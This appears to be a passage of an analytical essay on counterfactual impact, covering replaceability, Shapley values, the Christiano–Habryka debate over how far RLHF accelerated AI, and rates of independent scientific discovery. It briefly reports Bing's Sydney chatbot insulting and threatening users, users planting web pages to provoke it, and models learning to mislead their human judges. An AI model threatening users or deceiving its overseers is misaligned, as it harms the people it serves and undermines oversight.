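Even if all of that is true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. If the runner-up in the example could have done work worth the full 100, your impact would still have been 10, because their alternative was worth 10 more than yours. An act can also be wrong even if it doesn't change the result. As 80,000 Hours notes, most moral theories that don't judge acts by their consequences alone hold that it is wrong to shoot somebody even if a hitman is about to do it.

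A long queue of applicants is poor evidence that a replacement exists. When Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, recruited researchers in 2018, more than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and seemed to share its aims. According to Todd, it gave about 12 of them a trial lasting several months and hired five, although it could easily have paid for more. Kuhn said that the trading firm Jane Street hired everyone good enough, so accepting a job there took it from nobody. Christiano replied that a firm's standard depends on how crowded its industry is. As more people enter finance, firms slowly raise their standards, so someone is still displaced, but later or at another firm. That seems right for an established industry, but it applies less to a young field whose employers cannot find enough qualified people. Todd described technical AI safety research that way in 2020,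 though such a shortage may not last.

Potential replacements can also disappear because they all reason the same way. If five qualified people each turn down a useful job because they assume one of the other four will take it, the employer has to hire the sixth-best candidate or nobody. Ngo thought safety researchers had reasoned this way about dangerous work.

People disagree about how good the replacement would be. 80,000 Hours originally thought that banks' choices between their top candidates were probably close to random, so the person hired would be little better than the next. By 2020 Todd thought that the best candidate for a job at an organisation working on the most pressing problems might well have twice the impact of the runner-up. In that case, replaceability would remove at most half of the impact. If the runner-up in the example could have done work worth only 50, your impact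 would be 60 instead of 30. But Todd was giving an impression of hiring rounds, not a measurement. Employers also make mistakes, and candidates come first partly by luck, so the real gap is probably smaller than the gap in interview scores.

Timing matters most in growing organisations. A start-up with 50 employees and enough potential work for 1,000 may take years to fill its posts, and until then each new worker adds to the staff instead of displacing someone. Koehler remarked that such a worker may only be speeding up the organisation's growth. But if the job is to test an AI model before its release in six months, someone who would start in a year is not a replacement, however talented. The dispute over RLHF also depends on how long a replacement would have taken, but ideas don't fill vacancies, so the evidence has to come from how often people rediscover them.

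If a contributor's replacement would have had different aims, the contributor can change what work gets done as well as when. Suppose an AI company is choosing between two equally able candidates to lead its evaluations team, both available at the same time. One would test whether models deceive their operators, and the other would test whether they are rude to customers. The choice changes what the team looks for, but not how soon it starts. If later leaders keep the same tests, the person hired has caused a redirection.

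Different aims also change the displacement calculation. *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that someone who takes a job that others could have done equally well may mostly advance the priorities of the people they displace. Suppose the runner-up in the example leaves AI safety for an animal charity. They may value that work at 30, but if you value it at 5, your impact by your own standards is 100 + 5 − 80 − 20 = 5.

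Employees with unusual aims can use their position in ways that a typical replacement would not. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells staff at leading AI companies that they have rare influence that may soon disappear. One of its examples is a group of OpenAI employees whose concerns about the company's political activities led OpenAI to make clarifications and commitments. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, by contrast, advises against ever joining such a company. It argues that one more researcher is unlikely to greatly improve the odds, even if they resist the company's incentives, and that a contract might forbid them to take a useful alignment idea elsewhere. A safety-minded employee therefore redirects a company only if they keep their aims and have some say in what it does.

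### Replacing a funder or an organisation

A funder is easier to replace than a researcher in one respect, because one donor's money is as good as another's. It is uncertain, though, whether other donors would give, how soon, and what they would otherwise support. 80,000 Hours imagines that the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre, is $100,000 short. If one donor doesn't give, others will probably fill the gap in time. A donation from that donor would therefore let the others support something else, and the institute's leaders would spend less time raising money.

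Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that other donors would have paid the full sum, and that their next-best project does 60 per cent as much good per dollar. The $100,000 then does as much good as $72,000 of new money for the institute, $30,000 from the chance that no one else would have paid and $42,000 from the other donors' freed money. The donor's impact is that amount minus the good they could have done by using their money elsewhere. A donor who thinks only about replaceability might wait for the others to pay, but if they all wait, the institute spends months seeking money that they were all willing to give.

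Organisations have to make similar allowances when they estimate their own impact. When somebody changes career after taking advice from 80,000 Hours, the organisation usually assumes that they would have made the change eventually, and counts its contribution as a speed-up of one to three years. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, has assumed that pledgers would have given about 70 per cent of the money anyway, so $1 million in pledges counts as $300,000. Both figures are assumptions, but they at least lower the organisations' estimates of their own success.

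### When several contributors share a result

In a hypothetical example from 80,000 Hours, GiveWell, which researches charities, and The Life You Can Save, which promotes them, together raise $10. The money depends on both the research and the promotion, so nobody would have given anything if either group had been absent. If each group spends $6 because it expects to raise $10, they spend $12 in total to raise $10.

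It is also possible that neither group makes a difference to whether the promotion happens, because each would have done it if the other hadn't. If we count a shared result as 1, each of two groups has an impact of 1 when both are needed and 0 when either is enough. Their impacts add up to 2 in the first case and 0 in the second, although the result is the same. Each impact measures what would change if that group alone withdrew, so the impacts need not add up to the total result.

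The philosopher Derek Parfit examined such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and rejected dividing the result equally among the contributors. In his example, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform that lifts them out. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people elsewhere on your own. If you leave to save the ten, all 110 people live. If you stand on the platform instead, the ten die, even though equal division would credit you with 25 lives rather than ten.

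In another version, nobody can take your place, and you could save 50 people elsewhere. Your equal share of the rescue would be 25 people, which seems worse than saving 50, but if you leave, 100 people die. In both versions, the right choice comes from comparing what happens if you join with what happens if you don't.

Parfit also saw that this comparison can excuse people too easily. If two people shoot a third at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed, neither shooter made a difference to whether the victim died. He concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it does no harm by itself. The people responsible are the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Here that group includes both shooters but no bystanders. The same reasoning applies to rival AI laboratories that would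 each have released a dangerous system if the others had not.

In *Doing good together*, Hilary Greaves accepts that some of the best ways of doing good require people to coordinate, but denies that ethics has to treat groups as agents in addition to their members. Two laboratories can each ask what the other plans to do, as the two shooters can.

### The Shapley value

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide credit for a joint result. Each contributor's share, called their Shapley value, is what they add when they join those already present, averaged over every possible order of arrival. If either of two groups is enough to produce the result, the first to arrive adds 1 and the second adds 0, while if both are needed, the first adds 0 and the second adds 1. Each group comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2 in both cases.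 The values always add up to the total.

Shapley values solve the problem of the $12 fundraiser. GiveWell and The Life You Can Save would each get credit for $5, less than the $6 each had to spend, so they would call the project off. But suppose GiveWell has already done its research. The Life You Can Save should then go ahead and promote it, because spending a further $6 would raise $10, even though its Shapley value is still $5.

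Parfit's miners show the same weakness. With five possible rescuers and four needed, each has a Shapley value of 20 lives, which wrongly favours joining the rescue over saving ten people elsewhere. When only four people are available and all are needed, each has a value of 25, which wrongly favours leaving to save fifty others. The right choice often depends on whether the other people have already decided what to do, but the Shapley value is the same either way.

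The case for using Shapley values is stronger when people are planning together. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that needs all $2,000 and does 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project that does 10. If each donor claims all 15 units from the joint project, both will prefer it, and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. Each donor's Shapley value for the joint project is only 7.5, which correctly favours the separate projects. But the donors could reach the same answer by comparing the totals of 20 and 15. 80,000 Hours recommends this simpler method when funders risk overpaying for the work of several groups. Funders treat the groups as one and compare their total impact with their total cost.

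The Shapley value also depends on who counts as a contributor. If The Life You Can Save split into two teams and the fundraiser needed both, each of the three necessary contributors would get a third, and the organisation's share would rise from $5 to about $6.67 without any change in its work. 80,000 Hours raised this objection to equal shares, which match Shapley values when every contributor is necessary. It listed Shapley values as another option it had not yet evaluated, and proposed dividing credit by judgement for the time being.

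Calculating the values for a real technology would also require many baselines. For ten AI laboratories, someone would have to estimate what each of the 1,023 possible combinations would have built, with historical evidence about only one.

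## How far safety researchers brought forward training from human feedback

The fullest public attempt to estimate how far AI safety research brought a development forward is a debate about RLHF. In January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, Paul Christiano published a defence of his early work on the technique. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF had made ChatGPT a success and so had greatly accelerated AI. They mostly agreed about what had happened but disagreed about what would have happened without the research, and both gave numerical estimates.

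### From a backflip to ChatGPT

In RLHF, people look at pairs of outputs from an AI model and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The first model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model does the scoring, people need to judge only a small share of the first model's outputs.

Christiano first wrote about training from human feedback in 2015 and started full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He considered testing the idea with an algorithm in place of human judges, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real people would be more convincing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots, with people judging less than 1 per cent of what the programs did. One simulated robot learned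 to do a backflip. According to *Learning from human preferences*, by Amodei, Christiano and Ray, it looked far more elegant than a backflip learned from a formula the researchers wrote by hand.

Until then, most machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to had thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted to prove them wrong because the more ambitious safety methods he cared about also need such judgements. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue and a person decides which is right.

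Applying RLHF to language models took longer. A prototype in mid-2017 wasn't promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, built a larger team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano later took over the team, refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and left at the start of 2021. Colleagues used the method to build InstructGPT, a family of models that follow instructions.

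ChatGPT also developed from WebGPT, which answered questions using a web browser. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2024 that the next version clearly had to be conversational because people always want to ask follow-up questions. His team built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a language model that finished training in early 2022. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, recalls in *What just happened?* that Schulman had also presented WebGPT as alignment work, because a model that can look things up might be more honest.

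### Christiano's case

Christiano thought companies would have adopted RLHF without him once it mattered commercially, and that this became more certain every year. But he thought doing it early let researchers start sooner on the problems it leaves unsolved, such as models that learn to mislead their judges. He also thought it steered developers towards a cleaner method, with a reward they could adjust, when they might otherwise have relied on many makeshift fixes. The first benefit is a speed-up and the second would be a redirection. When a reader objected that work others would have done anyway must have had no net effect, Christiano replied, "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters."

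He thought the harm was small. In a footnote added long after the essay, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent between 2017 and 2020. An acceleration of 0.3 per cent over those four years would be about four days, which fits his guess that he brought powerful AI forward by "a few days". He called these wild guesses, and placed himself among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most but outside the top ten. He added that even if he had made the public wake up to AI a week earlier, this would have done little harm, because so few people were doing anything about the risks in 2018.

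Christiano conceded more about the benefits, saying that the head start on harder problems was worth less than he had hoped. Most of the methods meant to follow RLHF did not work well on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and seemed to start working only on later models. He had expected interesting results from one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that work better with small models. He still believed that building real systems had taught them things they could not have learned from theory.

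### From ten billion dollars to a few weeks

Habryka argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He wrote that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value, which together advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. He attributed at least half of this effect to RLHF. When analysts at UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

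He also denied that RLHF was overdetermined. He wrote that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT (the gap was actually almost two and a half years). He did not count Anthropic, because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

Christiano found the $10 billion figure unreasonable until Habryka explained that he was comparing it with all investment in AI in 2023, including what large companies spend internally. Habryka put that total at $200–500 billion. He thought it could vary by about half from year to year, and that half of this variation, or $50–125 billion, depended on which products succeeded. For the $10 billion figure to hold, ChatGPT had to account for only 8 to 20 per cent of that. Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of 2 to 5 per cent in total investment.

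If progress were proportional to spending, a year with 2 to 5 per cent more money would produce 7 to 18 extra days of progress. Extra money usually buys less than that, because teams duplicate each other's work. Christiano guessed that a one-year increase of this size would bring AGI forward by less than a week. Overall, he thought AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

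Habryka estimated that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending, and so did three to five times as much to hasten it. Multiplying the 7 to 18 days by three to five gives roughly 3 to 13 weeks. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had enormously affected the race between companies. If RLHF was responsible for half of ChatGPT's effect, its share of his estimate is 4 to 8 weeks.

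Another commenter doubted that the total was so high. If four technology giants each invested $50 billion in AI, and each employee cost $300,000 in salary and twice that in equipment, each company would need about 55,000 people working on AI. The companies employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people each, so the commenter guessed that the four together were investing closer to $50 billion. If the total was smaller, each extra dollar would matter more, but it would be less plausible that one chatbot had attracted an extra $10 billion.

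Christiano's main objection was that the $10 billion would have come later anyway. He suggested asking how much money ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. He thought ChatGPT caused a sensation because people had not noticed how good language models had become, and that they would have noticed eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have attracted the same $10 billion, ChatGPT's effect was like lending AI developers $10 billion for three and a half months, or about $2.9 billion for a year. If investors would not have noticed until two years after ChatGPT, the equivalent is $20 billion for a year.

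Schulman's account somewhat supports the shorter delay. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and early versions excited people at OpenAI so much that they forgot about chat for a while. But if OpenAI had offered GPT-4 only to software developers, as it first did with GPT-3, the public might have taken longer to notice.

Christiano also objected that Habryka's way of assigning credit would explain the growth of AI investment many times over, since OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions and better chips could each be credited with large sums too. He later weakened this objection. When causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up to the total variance, so the effects themselves can add up to much more than the typical variation. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100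 × 10² = 100². When several causes are all necessary, each can also be credited with the whole result, as GiveWell and The Life You Can Save could be for their fundraiser. Habryka's figure is therefore possible, but it cannot simply be added to similar figures for GPT-3 or for OpenAI as a whole.

Christiano told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023 that the publicity around ChatGPT had probably done net harm, though he was unsure. He said it had at least made governments start preparing. Without it, he thought, they might not have started until GPT-4 or its successor, leaving less time before AI became dangerous. He also guessed that if AI development slowed for a year, faster progress afterwards would cancel half to two thirds of the delay.

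### Could developers have done without RLHF?

How much credit RLHF deserves depends on what OpenAI would have used instead. The obvious substitute is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers that people have written or selected. Christiano thought a ChatGPT trained this way on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He gave more credit to the chat format, how easily people could try it, and improvements in the underlying model since GPT-3.

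Christiano's evidence was a comparison between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The first had learned to imitate outputs that human reviewers rated highly, and the second had gone through RLHF. In side-by-side tests he had seen, the second was only modestly better. Other commenters pointed out that the two models might also have had different training data. The first model had also learned from human ratings, so the comparison shows how much reinforcement learning adds, but it is little evidence about a world in which nobody had thought of using human feedback.

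A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care more about its worst answers than its typical ones, so average quality may also be the wrong thing to compare. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers by saying offensive things, and Habryka thought RLHF made this much easier to prevent.

Microsoft seemed to provide a test in February 2023, when it added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened users. Habryka concluded that Microsoft had spent months on the next-best alternative to RLHF and ended up with a product that wasn't commercially viable. But he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just done the supervised training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Sydney could also search the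 web, and users planted pages there to provoke it.

Schulman's interview further weakens the evidence from Sydney. OpenAI used all the methods of its main reinforcement-learning project to train the first instruction-following versions of GPT-4, but those versions still produced some "pretty unhinged outputs", so a powerful new model could evidently misbehave with or without RLHF.

In 2026 Ngo sided with Habryka in *What just happened?*, citing Sydney and an experiment with InstructGPT. OpenAI had found that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo takes the larger model to have already had supervised fine-tuning, which would mean that RLHF made a large difference. But OpenAI's sentence refers only to GPT-3. A comparison with an untuned GPT-3 shows the combined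 effect of supervised training and RLHF, so it cannot settle how much RLHF added.

The best evidence comes from Schulman, who knew how ChatGPT was made. Asked whether outsiders could have built it by fine-tuning OpenAI's models, he said that one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough. Several rounds of editing the model's outputs and training it on the corrections could have got "pretty close", but would have been "non-trivial". He also gave much of the credit to the chat format. People found it hard to say what completing a text helpfully meant, but they knew intuitively how a helpful robot should behave, so they produced more consistent training data for chat.

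This supports both Christiano's view that a substitute was available and Habryka's view that the substitute would have taken more work. A team that had a good model and knew what product it wanted to build might have needed some extra months, while one that had never seen ChatGPT might have needed longer just to decide that the effort was worthwhile.

Developers have since found ways to replace parts of RLHF. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a model judges answers against written principles, which reduces the need for human judges. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, still uses human comparisons but needs no separate reward model. Both came from people who already knew that RLHF worked, so they are poor evidence of what would have existed without it.

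RLHF's role in training has also changed. By 2025, developers were using reinforcement learning to improve models at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems. The model is rewarded for correct answers, so nobody has to say which answer they prefer. Most of the gains come from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. Human preferences still help shape how a chatbot talks to people, but they matter less to these newer gains than they did to ChatGPT.

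### Who else would have built it

When Habryka doubted that anyone else would have developed RLHF in time, Christiano replied that he thought Schulman would have built it or something equally good. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. He has since confirmed that GPT-3 changed his direction. This did not persuade Habryka, because Schulman was also concerned about safety and might have avoided the work if someone had argued strongly that it would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted that Schulman would have avoided it, since he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

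Habryka wanted to see an RLHF team with no connection to Christiano or his ideas. By 2022 it was hard to find one at a leading laboratory. The 2017 paper had authors at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, Irving had moved to DeepMind, and Amodei had co-founded Anthropic. Anyone else could read the paper. Others were interested in chat, and Google had built the chatbots Meena and LaMDA, but Schulman remembered them as being mostly for fun and little help with practical work.

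The search for a replacement also has to include the work that RLHF inspired. Anthropic published a conversation among its founders in which Amodei said that "the whole reason" for scaling up language models at OpenAI was that the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. Another founder added that the safety team had also wanted to forecast AI trends so that people would take it seriously. If Amodei's account is right, the plan to use RLHF helped produce GPT-3, and that contribution probably mattered more than anything RLHF did for ChatGPT.

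Christiano thought the best case against safety researchers was their part in training language models, but he denied that the field owed its models to them. Google researchers with no particular interest in alignment had invented the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and Alec Radford at OpenAI had trained one to predict text, also for reasons unrelated to alignment. Safety researchers may still have caused larger models to be built sooner. Christiano's estimate of a few days covers only his own involvement, not that of Amodei's team or the safety movement.

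Guesses about the speed-up from the wider community around LessWrong are far larger and even less certain. In one online exchange, a participant who had expected a figure of 10 to 40 years was surprised to hear that people put it at only about five. Another gave a probability of about 3 per cent that it was more than a decade. Neither showed how particular projects added up to a number of years.

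### What changed besides the date

Christiano said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that RLHF was "mostly a case of acceleration", and the evidence supports him. OpenAI had RLHF working on language models in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. But ChatGPT also needed a model as good as GPT-3.5, which did not exist until 2022. Having RLHF ready therefore sped up ChatGPT only by the time OpenAI would then have needed to develop the technique or a substitute.

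His claim that RLHF steered developers towards a cleaner method is harder to support. Schulman said that the repeated rounds of supervised training he had in mind would look "a bit more like RL", so developers who started with makeshift fixes might have arrived at something like RLHF within a few years. RLHF counts as a redirection only if developers would otherwise have stayed with those fixes.

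ChatGPT may have had a more lasting effect on who was competing. Habryka worried about this even more than about the lost weeks, because he expected Google and Microsoft to be less careful than the existing AGI laboratories and to make regulation harder. Another commenter thought large companies might welcome regulation that burdened their smaller rivals. ChatGPT only brought Google's and Microsoft's entry forward if both would have started competing after GPT-4 anyway, but if one of them would have stayed out for years, it changed who was building the technology, and RLHF was partly responsible for that.

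*The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* suggests another possible redirection. It accepts that DeepMind and OpenAI accelerated progress, but argues that people who blame the safety movement for this wrongly assume that AI companies would have cared about safety anyway. It imagines a history in which the movement's early thinkers never met the laboratories' founders. An invented history cannot show that AI would have come later or that its developers would have been more reckless. But if both are true, the same people brought AI forward and changed the aims of the companies building it. The few weeks of speed-up that Christiano and Habryka argued about would then measure only the first effect.

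## How often someone else would have made the same discovery

Christiano and Habryka used what they knew about a few colleagues to guess when someone else would have built RLHF. Sociologists and economists have studied the same question for science and technology in general by counting how often people make the same discovery independently. They call such a discovery a multiple. A discovery that only one person or team makes is a singleton.

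### Why lists of multiples cannot give a rate

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 multiples, which are discoveries that two or more people made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton had collected 264 by 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his conclusion that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons, or discoveries made only once. Once somebody announces a discovery, other people stop looking for it, so an apparent singleton may be a multiple that the announcement cut short. Henry Cavendish, for example, never published many of his discoveries, and other scientists made them again.

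These lists show that multiples happen but not how often, because nobody listed the discoveries made only once. Merton's 264 cases could come from a thousand discoveries or from millions. The collectors were also looking for multiples, and it was unclear what should count as one, since two people can reach the same idea by different routes and describe it in different words. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, critics harshly criticized the 1922 list for being imprecise about this.

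In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton also pointed out that historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others tried and failed. So nobody can say how many scientists must work on a problem to make a solution likely within, say, ten years. Merton thought this mattered for funding, because if funders try to avoid duplication by supporting only one team per problem, a discovery that once seemed inevitable may not happen for a long time.

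### Counting multiples across a whole field

To estimate a rate, researchers need to start with a whole population of projects and find out how many of them had a rival.

In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. More than 60 per cent said that another scientist had beaten them to publishing a discovery at least once in their careers, according to Hagstrom's *Competition in Science* (1974), and about a third were concerned that it might happen to their current work. For 1.2 per cent, somebody had already published the result they were working towards. In the review *How common is independent discovery?*, Matt Clancy uses this figure to estimate a risk of about 2.5 per cent over a whole project, assuming that people are halfway through a project on average. At that rate, a scientist would have about a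 64 per cent chance of being beaten at least once in 40 projects, which is consistent with the career figure.

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better data, from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals often require them to submit the finished model to a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it confidential until the team publishes. The archive's records therefore show when two teams finished closely related work before either could read the other's paper. Between 1999 and 2017, 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one discoverer.

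Painter and colleagues identified 3,488 technical terms that first appeared in evolutionary medicine papers between 2007 and 2011 and were used again in a later year. More than one paper introduced the same term in the same year in 197 cases, or 5.6 per cent. This probably overstates independent discovery, since the same person may have written both papers. Clancy thinks 2 to 3 per cent is plausible here too.

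Michaël Bikard, a researcher at the business school INSEAD, looked for pairs of papers that later authors habitually cite side by side, which can be a sign that they credit two teams with the same discovery. Bikard's program found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million mostly medical papers. It also measured how alike the papers in each pair were, including how similar their wording was, how many months apart they came out, and whether a journal had printed them back to back. The number of pairs is less than 0.1 per cent of the number of papers in the database, but the program could only recognise a pair if both papers had at least five citations and it had the full text of at least three papers citing both. The rate would be about 0.4 per cent if one paper in ten met these conditions, and nearly 4 per cent if only one in a hundred did.

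The lowest figure comes from patents. Until 2013, American law gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had applied earlier. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office opened a case called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Over roughly the same period, inventors filed about 6.3 million applications that led to patents, so at most about 0.02 per cent ended in an interference decision.

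That is less than a hundredth of the rate in structural biology, but the two figures measure different things. An interference required both inventors to apply for a patent and to claim much the same thing. The count omits inventors who decided against a full application, as Elisha Gray did in February 1876. Patents also cover many small variations that only one company has a reason to want.

### From a yearly rate to a waiting time

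Counterfactual impact depends on how much later a result would have come if you had never done the work. This is not quite the same as the chance that a rival beats you to it, but Clancy roughly converts that chance into a delay.

Suppose a project takes a year and there is a 2 to 3 per cent chance that somebody else publishes the result in that time. If you drop the project, that chance presumably stays the same in each following year. For a typical result, the chance that nobody else would publish it within 20 years is therefore 54 to 67 per cent (0.97^20 to 0.98^20).

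In the deadline model, a 2 to 3 per cent yearly chance of rediscovery corresponds to a rate h of about 0.02 to 0.03. The table shows how much the wait depends on h.

| Yearly chance that someone else finds it | Average wait | Nobody after 5 years | Nobody after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 125 years | 96% | 85% |
| 2% | 50 years | 90% | 67% |
| 3% | 33 years | 86% | 54% |
| 10% | 10 years | 59% | 12% |

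Clancy uses 10 per cent as an example of the yearly chance that somebody else would find an important idea. At that rate, somebody else would almost certainly find it within a generation. But if an AI safety technique has to be ready in five years, there is a 59 per cent chance that nobody else would find it in time.

The yearly rate of 2 to 3 per cent may be too high. If 2 to 3 per cent is instead the risk over a whole two-year project, the chance that nobody else finds the result within 20 years rises to between 74 and 82 per cent. If the yearly rate is only 0.1 per cent, that chance is 98 per cent.

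Measuring later rediscoveries directly would be better, but they are rare because people who could make them usually hear about the original first. Patent records partly solve this problem, because inventors sometimes apply to patent something that already has a patent. In a sample of 1.4 million American patents from 1999 to 2007, examiners later cited about 14 per cent as grounds for rejecting a new application as unoriginal, though they often objected to only part of it. Clancy estimates that at most 57 per cent of these rejections were serious enough to make the application fail, which gives a reinvention rate of up to 8 per cent per decade, or about 0.8 per cent a year.

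He puts little weight on this figure. It could be too high, because some of the later applicants may have copied the earlier invention, or too low, because other inventors may have searched the records, found the patent and given up. Another study suggests that some later applicants didn't know about the earlier invention. When the patent office began to publish applications after 18 months instead of keeping them secret until it granted a patent, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5 to 15 per cent.

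### When war divided science

Clancy's calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays the same for decades. That chance could rise as related knowledge accumulates, or fall as researchers move on to other subjects. Wars provide a test because they have cut groups of scientists off from each other, leaving each to make discoveries on its own.

During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's work fell by 85 per cent. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger translated the titles of scientific papers into English and measured how similar they were. Before 1914, American papers were about as close in subject to the most similar papers from Germany and its allies as to other American papers. After that, the two sides' papers became less similar every year until the war ended, and the gap did not fully close afterwards.

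Titles show what scientists were working on but not whether they reached the same results, and the war gave each side different problems to solve. Still, the drift is a reason to doubt that the rate of rediscovery is constant. Scientists take many of their questions from one another's papers, so a side that never sees a discovery may also never start on the questions that would lead to it, and its chance of making the discovery falls over time.

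The Cold War lasted much longer. Borjas and Doran describe how the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow from the 1930s that included Vladimir Arnold, who founded a branch of geometry as a young man. American mathematicians did far less in these areas than would be expected from their numbers. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years to a Soviet colleague, and learned that Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on such problems.

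Clancy's rates imply a large gap between the two countries' mathematical knowledge. Suppose the countries had been completely isolated from each other for 45 years and Soviet mathematicians had made discoveries at a steady pace. If Americans had a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year of making a given Soviet discovery themselves, they would have been missing 54 to 66 per cent of those discoveries at the end. With a 10 per cent chance, they would have been missing about 21 per cent.

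Nobody has matched the two bodies of work closely enough to choose between these figures. American mathematicians cited Soviet papers far more often after the isolation ended, so they had clearly missed something. But the total number of papers and the citations they received hardly changed. Perhaps the most important Soviet results had reached Americans anyway, or perhaps Americans had already found them independently. Clancy suggests checking how many of the hundred most-cited Soviet papers that stayed inside the country had an American equivalent.

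The chance of rediscovery can also rise. *Re-inventing Willis* traces repeated discoveries in one small area of mathematics, including the branching process, which describes how a family line grows or dies out. Bienaymé and Cournot worked it out in the 1840s, and Galton and Watson rediscovered it in the 1870s. Nobody else did for almost fifty years, but between 1922 and 1944 at least five people or pairs of people rediscovered it. Using the average rate over the whole century to predict the wait until the next rediscovery would have given much too short a wait in 1880 and much too long a wait in 1930.

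### Important ideas attract more rivals

The averages above give a forgettable paper the same weight as a famous one. This is a serious problem because people who ask about counterfactual impact usually have an important discovery in mind.

Hill and Stein tested whether important problems attract more competition. They predicted how many citations each protein structure would receive, using only what scientists could have known before starting, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. More teams worked on the proteins with higher predicted citations. The most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins with several discoverers also received more citations over five years, 26 compared with 17 for the rest. In Hagstrom's survey, frequently cited scientists were more likely to have been beaten to a discovery. Patent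 examiners also cite more valuable patents more often when rejecting later applicants.

Differences of this kind also affect how to interpret an average. Suppose half of all ideas have a 5 per cent yearly chance of rediscovery and the other half have none. If every idea instead had the average chance of 2.5 per cent, the share not yet rediscovered after 20 years would be 60 per cent. With the uneven split, it would be 68 per cent and would never fall below half.

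Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same unevenness on a much larger scale. If every discovery were equally likely to attract extra discoverers, the number of discoverers per discovery would follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent chance events produce. Merton had assumed something like this. With an average of one discoverer per possible discovery, 37 per cent of possible discoveries would have no discoverer, 37 per cent would have one, and only 8 per cent would have three or more. But in Merton's own list, in a later list of 1,434 multiples, and in protein data, a few discoveries had far more discoverers than a Poisson distribution would produce.

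Li and colleagues also looked for multiples among 40 million journal articles by searching for groups of influential papers that had each displaced the same earlier work, meaning that later authors cited the new paper and stopped citing the old one. Papers by Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for instance, both displaced a 1931 paper by Kurt Gödel. This method can't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that breakthroughs are inevitable, because two papers can replace the same predecessor without containing the same discovery, and their authors may not have worked independently. One of the examples is the double-helix structure of DNA, which Li and colleagues credit to Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as well as to James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin and Gosling's X-ray evidence.

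The method can also miss real multiples. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, showed that when one twin paper cites the other, the citing paper's score for displacing earlier work can drop from the highest possible value to the lowest. They developed a measure that uses the wider network of citations, and examined the ten papers on which the old and new measures disagreed most. All ten were either simultaneous discoveries or single discoveries that their authors had split between two papers.

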